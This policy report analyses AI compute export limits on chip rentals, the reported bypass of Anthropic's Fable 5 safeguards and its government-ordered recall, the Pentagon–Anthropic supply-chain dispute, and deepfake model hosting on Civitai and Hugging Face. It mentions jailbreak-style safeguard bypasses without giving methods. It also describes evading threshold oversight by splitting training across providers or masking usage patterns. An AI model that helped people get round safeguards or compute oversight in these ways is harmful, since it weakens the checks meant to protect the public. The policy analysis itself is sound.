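An H100's TPP (its speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers) is 15,832. The limit of 12 million divided by that figure is 757.96, so a data centre can rent out up to 757 H100s without a licence. The table applies the same calculation to chip ratings from a second National Law Review (2026) article.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips allowed without a licence |
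|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |

All of a data centre's customers from embargoed countries share this allowance, so two Chinese companies that rented 400 H100s each would together exceed it. "Linked data centres", which are sites that pool their resources and workloads, also count as one data centre, even if only a digital network joins them. A cloud company therefore can't multiply its allowance by spreading Chinese customers over ten connected buildings.

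The limit is tight for frontier training. Matching the 100,000 chips that xAI had in Colossus at the end of 2024 would take about 132 unlinked providers, each renting out its full allowance of H100s. Chips training one model must exchange results constantly, and slow connections between 132 sites would leave most of them idle. In the counting rule's terms, the limit leaves every compliant provider with almost no spare supply, so a frontier project could succeed only if a large provider ignored the remote-access rule or got a licence.

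The limit is much looser for smaller projects, because TPP measures speed, not total work. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At that rate, 757 H100s could do the job in about five months. The figure leaves out failed runs and experiments, and V3 dates from 2024, so such a model would be far behind the best of 2026. But algorithms keep improving, so the limit will allow better models each year unless BIS lowers it.

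A safety norm against a particular capability would need a lower threshold, which would be hard to enforce from outside. The 757 chips and their servers draw roughly a megawatt, about a hundredth of the power of the huge data centres that Sastry and colleagues considered easy to find. Only the provider's records would show that a customer was using the chips for a forbidden run.

The AI Diffusion Rule had allowed a buyer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. WilmerHale calls the new limit "notably low" by comparison. But the two limits aren't strictly comparable, because the older one covered chips bought in a year and the new one covers computing on offer at a given time.

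### Why providers would have to share records

The limit applies to each provider, not to each developer. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of five unlinked providers, each provider would be under the limit, at about 11 million TPP, but the developer would have 3,500 chips and about 55 million TPP in total. That is more than four times what any one provider could rent to it without a licence.

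The same gap would affect a norm based on the total compute used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The number of operations is

*C* = *N* × *P* × *U* × *T*

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the peak speed of each, *U* is the fraction of that speed they actually achieve, and *T* is the time in seconds.

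If each of the five providers rents out its 700 H100s for 90 days and the chips run at 40% of peak speed, each provider supplies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of the EU threshold. Together they supply about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold. Training one model at five sites would be slower than at one, but researchers have developed methods that let sites exchange updates only occasionally. Other parts of development, such as generating practice data for a model, are even easier to divide.

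The five sites might count as linked under the US rule if a customer connected them closely enough. But each provider sees only its own end of the connection and may not know that the other four exist, so someone has to add up the rentals across all five.

Providers could report each large customer's ultimate parent, number of chips and hours of use to a regulator, which would add up the figures for each parent company. They wouldn't need to measure *U*, because setting it to 1 gives an upper bound that can be calculated from the bill. In the example, the bound would be about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations per provider and 2.7 × 10²⁵ in total. The regulator could ignore customers whose upper bound was below the threshold and look more closely at the rest. If the regulator held the records, competing cloud companies would not have to show one another their customer lists.

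The US rule does not go this far, because its monthly reports list the chips shipped to American-owned companies in the five countries but not the customers who later rent them. A shared register would fail if developers could rent through shell companies, so it would depend on the ownership checks that the rule does require.

### When sellers go further than the law

Nvidia set its own limit on Chinese rentals before the government did. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia had been giving this instruction verbally since the summer, and it applied only to new contracts.

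Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, citing CNBC, gives a different version of the limit, in which Nvidia refused to sell to companies that rented more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese customers. The two versions would give different results if Chinese customers paid more per chip than others did. In both versions, Nvidia's limit was far looser for large providers than the government's. A neocloud with 100,000 H100s could have rented 50,000 to Chinese companies, 66 times what the rule now allows without a licence.

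After BIS announced the rule, chip sellers reportedly told neoclouds that they would get no more Nvidia chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* notes that CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, and that neither Nvidia nor BIS immediately responded. The other press accounts repeat CNBC's report, so it is unclear how many sellers have given this warning or whether they will act on it.

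If the report is right, sellers are using their control over supply to discipline their buyers, much as Visa did with the banks that served spammers. They have a reason to go further than the law requires. To sell safely to a neocloud with a few Chinese customers, a seller would have to trace who owns every customer, add up their use across linked sites and allow for later changes. Suppose the neocloud's Chinese business is worth $1 million in margin to the seller, the checks cost $300,000, and a mistake carries a 1% chance of a $100 million penalty. The expected cost is $1.3 million, so the seller would rather ban the business, even if all of it is legal.

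A complete ban is simpler to check than a limit of 757 chips, and it prevents a developer from combining small rentals from several providers. But it cuts off customers that the government chose not to restrict, such as a Chinese university renting 50 chips or a shopping site that needs a recommender system. A neocloud threatened with losing its chips can only complain to the seller, whereas an applicant refused by BIS can ask for its reasons.

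Over-compliance could be a bigger problem for a safety norm, because it is harder to judge whether a training run is safe than whether a company is Chinese. If sellers could face penalties for misjudging safety, they might refuse small laboratories and academic researchers whose orders weren't worth the cost of checking, and keep serving the large developers that the norm was mainly meant for.

The ban also has a financial cost. CNBC reported that sellers seemed to be looking for new buyers for GPUs meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Outlook India's *Nvidia Chip Sellers Warn Neoclouds Against Serving Chinese Firms* points out that neoclouds need to keep expensive hardware in constant use, so losing those customers could hurt them badly. As long as other customers take the capacity, neoclouds have little reason to defy the sellers. If demand fell and chips sat idle, the few neoclouds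 still willing to serve Chinese companies could charge them a high price.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Through the ownership checks, a neocloud's chip supplier learns about the neocloud's customers. Some of those customers may not want Nvidia to have this information, since Nvidia invests in AI developers that compete with them. An independent auditor could reduce this problem by examining the customer list and telling the seller only whether the data centre was within the limit. BIS may not accept the auditor's certificate, however, because it expects sellers to be able to hand over details of the checks.

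Another concern is that the government could use cloud companies to monitor what people do with computers. Heim and colleagues reply that oversight can concentrate on very large users and rely on data about how much computing they use, without looking at what they run. That works for a norm with a per-customer threshold, because a provider could leave everyone below it alone.

It works less well for the US rule. All Chinese customers share one allowance, and even a company that rents eight chips counts towards it, so a provider near the limit has to check the ownership of its small customers too. With a limit per customer and the shared register, providers would have to check the identity of far fewer people.

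Usage data can also mislead, because a developer could disguise a training run by inserting pauses or extra traffic, although this would waste some of the computing it was paying for. To be surer, a provider would have to inspect the customer's code or use chips that can produce proof of what they have run, a method that Sastry and colleagues say still needs research. The extra certainty wouldn't justify the intrusion for most customers, but it might for the few that rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

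### The Northern Virginia problem

The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because it covers only exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that loses its chips in Malaysia can therefore look for replacements in the United States. McGuire, who otherwise thinks well of the rule, called this a "huge loophole" and predicted that Northern Virginia, which has many data centres, would become the centre of Chinese AI.

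The counting rule supports his concern, because any blocking set must include American cloud companies if their rentals can replace foreign ones. These companies can currently serve Chinese customers without a licence. How much business moves to them will depend on whether they have spare chips and whether they are willing to be seen renting them to Chinese companies just after the US government tried to stop the practice.

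Such a move would defeat the export ban, but it might help enforce a safety norm. American authorities can demand records from a data centre in Virginia much more easily than from one in Johor, and they could make service conditional on safety tests. A government that wanted to supervise a foreign developer, and not only hold it back, might prefer it to rent in the United States.

McGuire says Commerce already has the authority to close the gap. The 2024 draft rule on customer identification would have been a start, because it applied to American cloud companies with foreign customers. It relied on the president's emergency powers instead of export control law, so it did not depend on a chip crossing a border.

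### Whether BIS can regulate rentals

BIS's authority is disputed even for foreign data centres. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology. For years BIS told companies that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider sends the user none of these things. WilmerHale regards the new rule as a major exception to that guidance and doubts whether BIS has authority for all of it. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it once thought it needed a new law.

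The rule gets around this by regulating chips according to their use. Export controls have long restricted goods that are harmless in themselves but meant for a weapons programme, so requiring a licence to ship chips that will be rented to Chinese customers is fairly conventional. It is harder to justify BIS's claim that a chip undergoes a "transfer" when it stays in the same rack with the same owner and only the customer changes. A court could uphold the licence requirement for shipments but reject the "transfer" claim, which would leave BIS with little control over chips already abroad. A challenge might be slow to come, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from much of the ordinary court review of government agencies, and a company might have to wait until BIS tried to punish it.

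BIS also claims that many past rentals were illegal. In October 2023 it began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any country "for an entity" based in China. Most companies took this phrase to mean a Chinese buyer or recipient. BIS now maintains that the phrase always covered a Chinese company that rented more than half of a data centre's computing from abroad, and it advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. The threshold resembles Nvidia's 50% limit, although no public evidence shows that Nvidia had this interpretation in mind.

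Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". McGuire suggested that the government could still use them against Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation, without proving that any chips went to China. But a data centre that rented 60% of its chips to ByteDance in 2024 could point to BIS's own guidance that cloud services were not covered. If BIS punishes such companies anyway, other providers will have less reason to trust its guidance when deciding whom they can serve.

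The rule was in force in early December 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), dated 3 December, mentions no change to the rule since it was published. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the rule afterwards. President Trump could also give it up in negotiations with China. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official on China, said on ChinaTalk that Trump was about to meet Chinese leaders who want such rules gone, and that he seemed hardly aware his administration had issued this one.

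Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. WilmerHale notes that BIS neither defines "significant" for this purpose nor identifies which prohibition these licences would lift. BIS will judge applications case by case, so an operator in Johor cannot yet know whether it will have to give up its Chinese customers or its future supply of chips.

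## A cloud host with other interests: Amazon and Anthropic in 2026

Under the November 2026 rule, cloud companies are expected to check on customers, but a cloud company may own part of a customer or compete with it. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and also competes with it. In June 2026 Amazon reportedly told US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's new model. The government then imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from every customer. These controls were closer to an AI safety norm than the chip controls are, because officials feared that attackers would misuse the model itself. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had pressured Anthropic's business partners for nearly the opposite purpose, to make the company drop its own limits on military use.

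### What Amazon owns and what it sells

Press figures for Amazon's investment differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on the companies' filings, Amazon paid $8 billion for convertible notes (loans that the holder can swap for shares) between 2023 and 2025, and $10 billion for preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic could still draw another $15 billion. These sums total $33 billion, so the "up to $25 billion" in The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* probably leaves out the first $8 billion.

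The holding is worth far more than Amazon paid for it. The Miami Herald reports that Amazon valued it at $74.2 billion in its accounts for the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's latest funding round valued the company at $380 billion. By May the company's value had reached $965 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* describes the prospectus that Anthropic amended in November, before its planned stock market listing. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. They would make up 14.7% of the company after the listing, worth at least $135 billion at the proposed price, or 23.8% if Amazon converted all its notes.

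Amazon also rents computing to Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It has made similar promises to Google ($114.5 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion).

All three cloud companies resell Claude to their customers and keep a fee. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The three also compete with Anthropic through their own models. In its third-quarter results, Amazon lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beside Anthropic's latest models on Bedrock, its service for renting access to models.

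Amazon's stake in Anthropic is a bigger obstacle to refusing service than the lost sales would be. AWS kept about 39% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter. At that rate, Anthropic's minimum spending of $11 billion a year would earn Amazon about $4.3 billion. A 5% fall in a $135 billion stake would cost Amazon $6.75 billion. *E* would therefore probably outweigh *M* in the participation condition if cutting off Anthropic reduced its value even modestly.

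Amazon's refusal might not have stopped Anthropic, because Google and Microsoft could have continued to supply it, though it is uncertain how much capacity they could have added. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that moving its work to other providers would be costly and slow, and that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand for chips.

Reporting a problem is much easier than refusing service, because one provider can do it alone. The provider also keeps its customer, at least until the government acts on the report.

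### From release to recall in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, but it has more safeguards, including some against use in cyberattacks.

| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | Company announcement |
| By 12 June | Amazon tells officials about a bypass | Press reports |
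| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order | Company statement; a US official confirmed the order |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm Eastern | Fable 5 stops answering an independent tester | Tester's log |
| Late June | Over 100 US companies and agencies regain Mythos 5 | Press report |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Statements by Anthropic and the Commerce Secretary |
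| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Company announcement |

The order barred access by any foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to shut out all customers to be sure of complying. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes a warning in the prospectus that customer checks vary by access channel. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities can obey such an order only by cutting everyone off, so better know-your-customer checks would have made a narrower suspension possible.

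Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, had a program send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The last reply came a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, treats the order as a new use of export control powers. The order also worked far faster than enforcement through chips, because a developer that runs a model on rented servers can switch it off worldwide at once.

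### What each side says

Amazon's part in these events is the least well documented. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. In its public statement, Anthropic mentions a report that it believes led to the order, but doesn't say who wrote it.

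RANE's *U.S. Anthropic export controls chill U.S. AI industry* (2026) differs on an important detail. In its account, Amazon's report described a way into Mythos 5, and the White House worried that China could get access to that model. Fable and Mythos 5 are so similar that this may be loose wording. But a method that removed all of Fable's extra safeguards would be much more serious than one that got a few forbidden answers.

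The government says it acted to protect national security, because hostile users might bypass the safeguards. It also blames Anthropic for not dealing with the problem itself. This criticism has some support. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

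Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that a recall was justified. It distinguishes a universal bypass, which unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, from a narrow one, which works only in particular circumstances. Anthropic says that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal bypass. It says the weakness it had seen was narrow and revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argues that recalling models for such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses.

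Amazon's response was that governments seek its counsel. This leaves open whether officials had asked about Fable or Jassy raised the matter himself.

Anthropic's argument about other models is strong if true, since withdrawing Fable would then have denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't check its claim without seeing the report. The government's case is even harder to assess, because Anthropic says the order gave no specific details and officials described the evidence only verbally. The model's quick return is consistent with either a minor flaw or a serious one that Anthropic repaired.

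The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass must be before a developer has to withdraw a model. Anthropic's commitments on 30 June partly address this. According to Bove, the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to develop a common scale for the severity of bypasses and a shared plan for responding to them.

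A common scale would make it harder to recall a model on a vague suspicion. But it would do little to prevent bias if the cloud companies also did the scoring, because each would be grading its own models and a competitor's.

### Three ways to read Amazon's conduct

Amazon may have reported the bypass out of concern for safety, even though this could hurt its investment. It had put another $10 billion into Anthropic that same quarter, so it had good reason to want the new model to succeed.

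The suspension's direct cost to Amazon was probably small. Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. At the second quarter's level of sales, that comes to less than $400 million over the roughly 18 days without Fable, shared among all the partners. Amazon would have lost only part of this even if every fee had come from Fable, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. Amazon may also have expected the government to ask for a repair rather than order a worldwide shutdown.

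Reporting might even have served Amazon's financial interest. If attackers had used Fable to do serious damage, Amazon would have suffered as an investor and reseller, and perhaps as a target, since it runs much of the world's computing. So Amazon's report doesn't show that it was willing to make a large sacrifice for safety.

The competitive reading, that Amazon hoped to move customers to other models it sells, is unlikely, at least over a few weeks. Anthropic itself warns investors that cloud companies could favour their own products in pricing, placement or access to computing. But if the suspension took just 1% off Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, a 14.7% owner would lose about $1.4 billion. To break even, AWS would have had to increase its operating profit by around two-fifths for the whole 18 days, judging by its third-quarter results. Willison's log also shows that users who asked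 for Fable got a message recommending Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

The competitive reading is a little more plausible if we consider Amazon's long-term interests. An investor could want its partner to succeed but stay dependent, and a clash with the government might make Anthropic more willing to accept Amazon's terms. No public evidence shows that Amazon had this in mind.

Competition authorities have examined this combination of roles without settling whether it does harm. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at Amazon's partnership with Anthropic and concluded that it lacked jurisdiction to open a full merger investigation. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold, and the two companies together did not meet the alternative test of a 25% share of supply.

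In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud companies, and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law. Access to this information could help a host notice a dangerous model, but it could also help the host compete with the model's developer. A rule that stopped hosts from learning about their customers would therefore protect competition but reduce safety somewhat.

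Amazon may also have wanted to protect its relationship with the government, an important AWS customer. If officials later learned that Amazon had known of a weakness and not told them, the company could lose contracts or goodwill worth more than the fees from one model. This would explain why Jassy reportedly went to a cabinet member, and it fits Amazon's remark about counsel. The Treasury was a natural choice if it was already shaping AI export policy, as it did with the November rule.

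A company could report the same weakness to the same official either for safety or to serve the government, so the two motives are hard to separate. Amazon, Anthropic or the government could release some evidence that would help.

| Evidence | Safety | Competition | Service to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Amazon told Anthropic | Early enough for a repair | Late or never | When officials agreed |
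| Which models Amazon tested | Its own and OpenAI's as well | Mainly Anthropic's | Those that officials asked about |
| What Amazon asked for | A repair, or withdrawal if that failed | Withdrawal, even if a repair was possible | Whatever officials wanted |
| Sales on Bedrock in June | No special effort | A prepared campaign for other models | No special effort |

The tests on other models would be the most informative. Anthropic says that the capabilities in the report were widely available, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Amazon had found those capabilities in other models but reported only Fable, a safety motive would be hard to believe. If it had tested several models and only Fable had failed, Anthropic's defence would look much weaker.

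On present evidence, it is more plausible that Amazon acted from some mixture of concern for safety and a wish to serve the government than that it was trying to damage Anthropic. Its motive matters less than how the government handled its report. A self-interested warning can be correct, and the government doesn't have to trust Amazon if it tests the claim itself. Public evidence doesn't show how thoroughly officials tested the claim before they sent the order.

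### The Defense Department and Anthropic's partners

The Defense Department dispute concerned a norm that Anthropic had set for itself. The company had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for all lawful uses.

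On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, and they directed federal agencies, contractors and suppliers to end ties with it (NTD, *Federal Judge Blocks Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk*). Taken literally, this would have been a severe threat, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors and provide much of Anthropic's computing and a large part of its sales. If all three had cut off Anthropic, the remaining suppliers could hardly have replaced them quickly.

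The formal orders were much narrower. In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and prohibited contractors from using them in defence work. A designation of this kind also requires contractors to certify that they are not using the products in that work, according to RANE's *U.S. federal judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's punitive actions against Anthropic* (2026). Amazon therefore could not use Claude on a project for the department, but could still sell it to a bank and rent servers to Anthropic.

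The cloud companies stayed with Anthropic. In March Google signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of shares at the listing. Amazon agreed its new hosting deal in April and made its further investments that quarter. All three companies were still reselling Claude when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. They had little reason to leave, since the formal orders let them keep both their defence contracts and their business with Anthropic.

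Smaller partners may have been more cautious. Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the court its business partners were reconsidering their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) notes that Anthropic repeated the concern to investors in its prospectus. But the whole defence contract was worth less than 2% of the company's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, and Anthropic kept its two restrictions.

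### How the courts ruled

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March because each rested on a different law. In California, Judge Rita Lin paused one of them on 26 March, along with the president's order that federal agencies stop using Claude. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* explains that Lin expected Anthropic to win its arguments about free speech, due process and the limits of the department's legal powers.

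The judge struck down that designation on 27 August. She found that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", did not cover a company openly enforcing limits in its contract. She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing it for public criticism. She observed that the department had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

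The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the second designation, refusing to suspend it in April and upholding it two to one on 25 September. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

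Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose. Sabotage is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about it, whereas a buyer can plan around a limit that the seller announces in advance. The majority's best reply is that a supplier can still harm a military user by changing what a product will do after the armed forces have come to rely on it.

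National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* suggests that, under the majority's reading, the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. A cloud company that built safety limits into the services it sells to the Defense Department might face the same argument. Providers therefore take less risk when they enforce a norm on ordinary customers than on the government, which can punish them for it.

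The California ruling did not help contractors much, because the surviving designation still bars them from using Claude in defence work. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

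## Model hosting: Civitai, Hugging Face and re-uploaded models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer within hours because the model ran only on servers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw it this way. Anyone who then wants to limit the model's spread has to turn to the sites that host it.

The best-documented attempt to enforce a norm through model hosts concerns image generators that depict real people without their consent, often naked. Hosts set the norm against these models in their own policies, and payment companies and lawmakers pushed them to tighten it. The case shows what happens when one host removes published weights and others keep them, although the norm isn't about catastrophic risk.

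### What a host controls

A host stores a model's files and pays to deliver them. It also runs the search engine people use to find the model and displays the download counts and comments that help them decide whether to trust it. Some hosts let visitors run a model without downloading it, or pass money from users to the model's maker. A host can also attach conditions to downloads. Hugging Face, the largest general-purpose host, lets a model's owner require users to accept a licence and give contact details first.

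Once someone has downloaded the weights, the host has no control over that copy. They can run it offline, retrain it or upload it elsewhere. The host can still delete its own page, along with the comments and the search listing, but another site can rebuild most of these.

Hosting therefore gives the worst possible result under the counting rule. A user needs only one copy, and any host that has the file can supply as many copies as people want, so the blocking set is every host that has it. Even that may not be enough, because some files can be shared without a host that could refuse. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) surveys hosts including a peer-to-peer service, where users' computers exchange the files and no company can refuse to supply them.

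### GPT-4chan and the missing rulebook

Hugging Face first faced the problem publicly in the summer of 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher, had retrained the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a section of the message board 4chan known for far-right hatred. A bot running the retrained model, GPT-4chan, posted there more than 30,000 times, and Kilcher uploaded the model to Hugging Face.

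Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. After three days its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate." But he offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors run it with a click. Staff later decided to block access completely.

One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale think models are hard to moderate because they are both tools and content. A model can memorise parts of its training data (at least 1% for GPT-J, according to a study they cite), so hosting a model that has memorised illegal material may amount to hosting the material. But a model can also produce material that wasn't in its data, and the same model may be used to detect hate speech or to write it. A host therefore has to predict how people will use a model, whereas it can judge a photograph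 by looking at it.

Hosts got little help from the law. Gorwa and Veale explain that under the EU's AI Act, a host is neither the developer nor the user of a model. Regulators could perhaps classify it as a distributor, but that would conflict with older rules that protect websites from liability for their users' uploads. National authorities have general powers to order the removal of dangerous products, which they could apply to AI systems.

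### How Civitai came to ban models of real people

Civitai, an American site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022. Most of the models in dispute are LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a large image generator to a particular style or person. Compute controls can't prevent anyone from making one. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found online guides to making a LoRA of a person with only about 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes.

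They also collected data on all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024, which had almost 15 million downloads in total. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they had to infer sexual intent from tags and descriptions. About 15% of the models were tagged "sexy" and very few were tagged "nude", but uploaders had an obvious reason to hide sexual intent.

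Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site, but not models that could produce them, so these uploaders could comply by choosing innocent examples for a model's page. Civitai seems to have been much stricter about child abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built to produce it, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models of real-looking children.

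Civitai tightened its content-safety requirements on 23 April 2025, and in May it banned models that recreate a real person's likeness. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) attributes the May ban to new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Despite the ban, Civitai's card payments reportedly stopped the same month because its card processor did not want to serve a site that allowed AI-generated explicit content of any kind.

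The payment companies were probably pivotal to Civitai's decision. The site could have removed these models at any time since 2022 but had chosen not to. Without card payments, it stood to lose income from all its users, including those who had never downloaded a celebrity model. The new laws gave it a weaker reason to act. The main American law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, requires websites to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't cover the models that make them. Still, the two pressures arrived together, and Civitai may have expected stricter laws to follow.

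The processor also gave up its influence over Civitai by leaving. While it handled Civitai's payments, it could require further changes as a condition of continued service. After it left, Civitai's remaining reason to satisfy card companies was the hope of regaining their service.

Payment pressure had much less effect on the people who made the models. Users could tip them in Buzz, a currency that Civitai sold, but tips for all 34,439 celebrity models came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. The sellers of pirated software in the spam studies closed because they could no longer collect money from customers, but most makers of celebrity models had hardly any income to lose and could keep sharing their models wherever someone would host the files for free.

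### Where the removed models went

Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting by the news site 404 Media that the ban was a "major blow" to the people producing this material. But some of them soon organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face.

The broadest data on copying come from Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They searched eight hosting sites with 99 keywords, used a language model to classify the results, and identified 23,947 image models that openly offered something the major hosts ban or restrict. Experts who checked a sample of 500 models agreed with the classification about 90% of the time. The definition covers much more than deepfakes. About three-quarters of the models offer sexual content, much of which is legal in many countries, and 38% copy characters protected by intellectual property law. Only 935 depict real people. The study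 probably misses many models whose makers don't reveal their purpose.

On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. The batch made up almost half of the study's models from that month. Wang and colleagues call this a migration, although it may have been a single bulk copy by the archive rather than thousands of decisions by uploaders. Civitai kept growing, gaining 451 models of the kinds in the study in April and 446 in May.

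By May 2026 the archive listed 8,318 of the models, including 997 that Civitai had removed. Visitors could still get the removed models through the archive. The study can't show how many people stopped looking for the models after they disappeared from Civitai.

Other models had never left Civitai. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often signal abusive image or video models, and got more than 29,000 results, mostly on Civitai. Such a word in a model's name proves little by itself, but with this many matches a year after the ban, Civitai had probably not found everything its rules prohibited.

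### Would it help if Hugging Face refused too?

The archive is mainly an index that links to copies of the files on other sites, chiefly Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues followed its Hugging Face links and found 3,820 different files in 942 repositories (roughly, shared folders), uploaded by only 424 accounts. These accounts look like a promising target, since one company could close them all quickly.

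Closing them would affect a minority of the archive's list, however.

| How the archive leads visitors to a model | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link to a copy on Hugging Face, sometimes with others | 2,099 | 25% |
| Direct links to copies on other sites only | 3,665 | 44% |
| Only a link to the model's page on another site | 2,554 | 31% |

If Hugging Face deleted every file, about three-quarters of the listed models would keep all their present links. The 997 models that Civitai had removed would probably be affected more, because their original pages no longer exist and the archive needs a copy elsewhere. It is unclear how many of them depend on Hugging Face.

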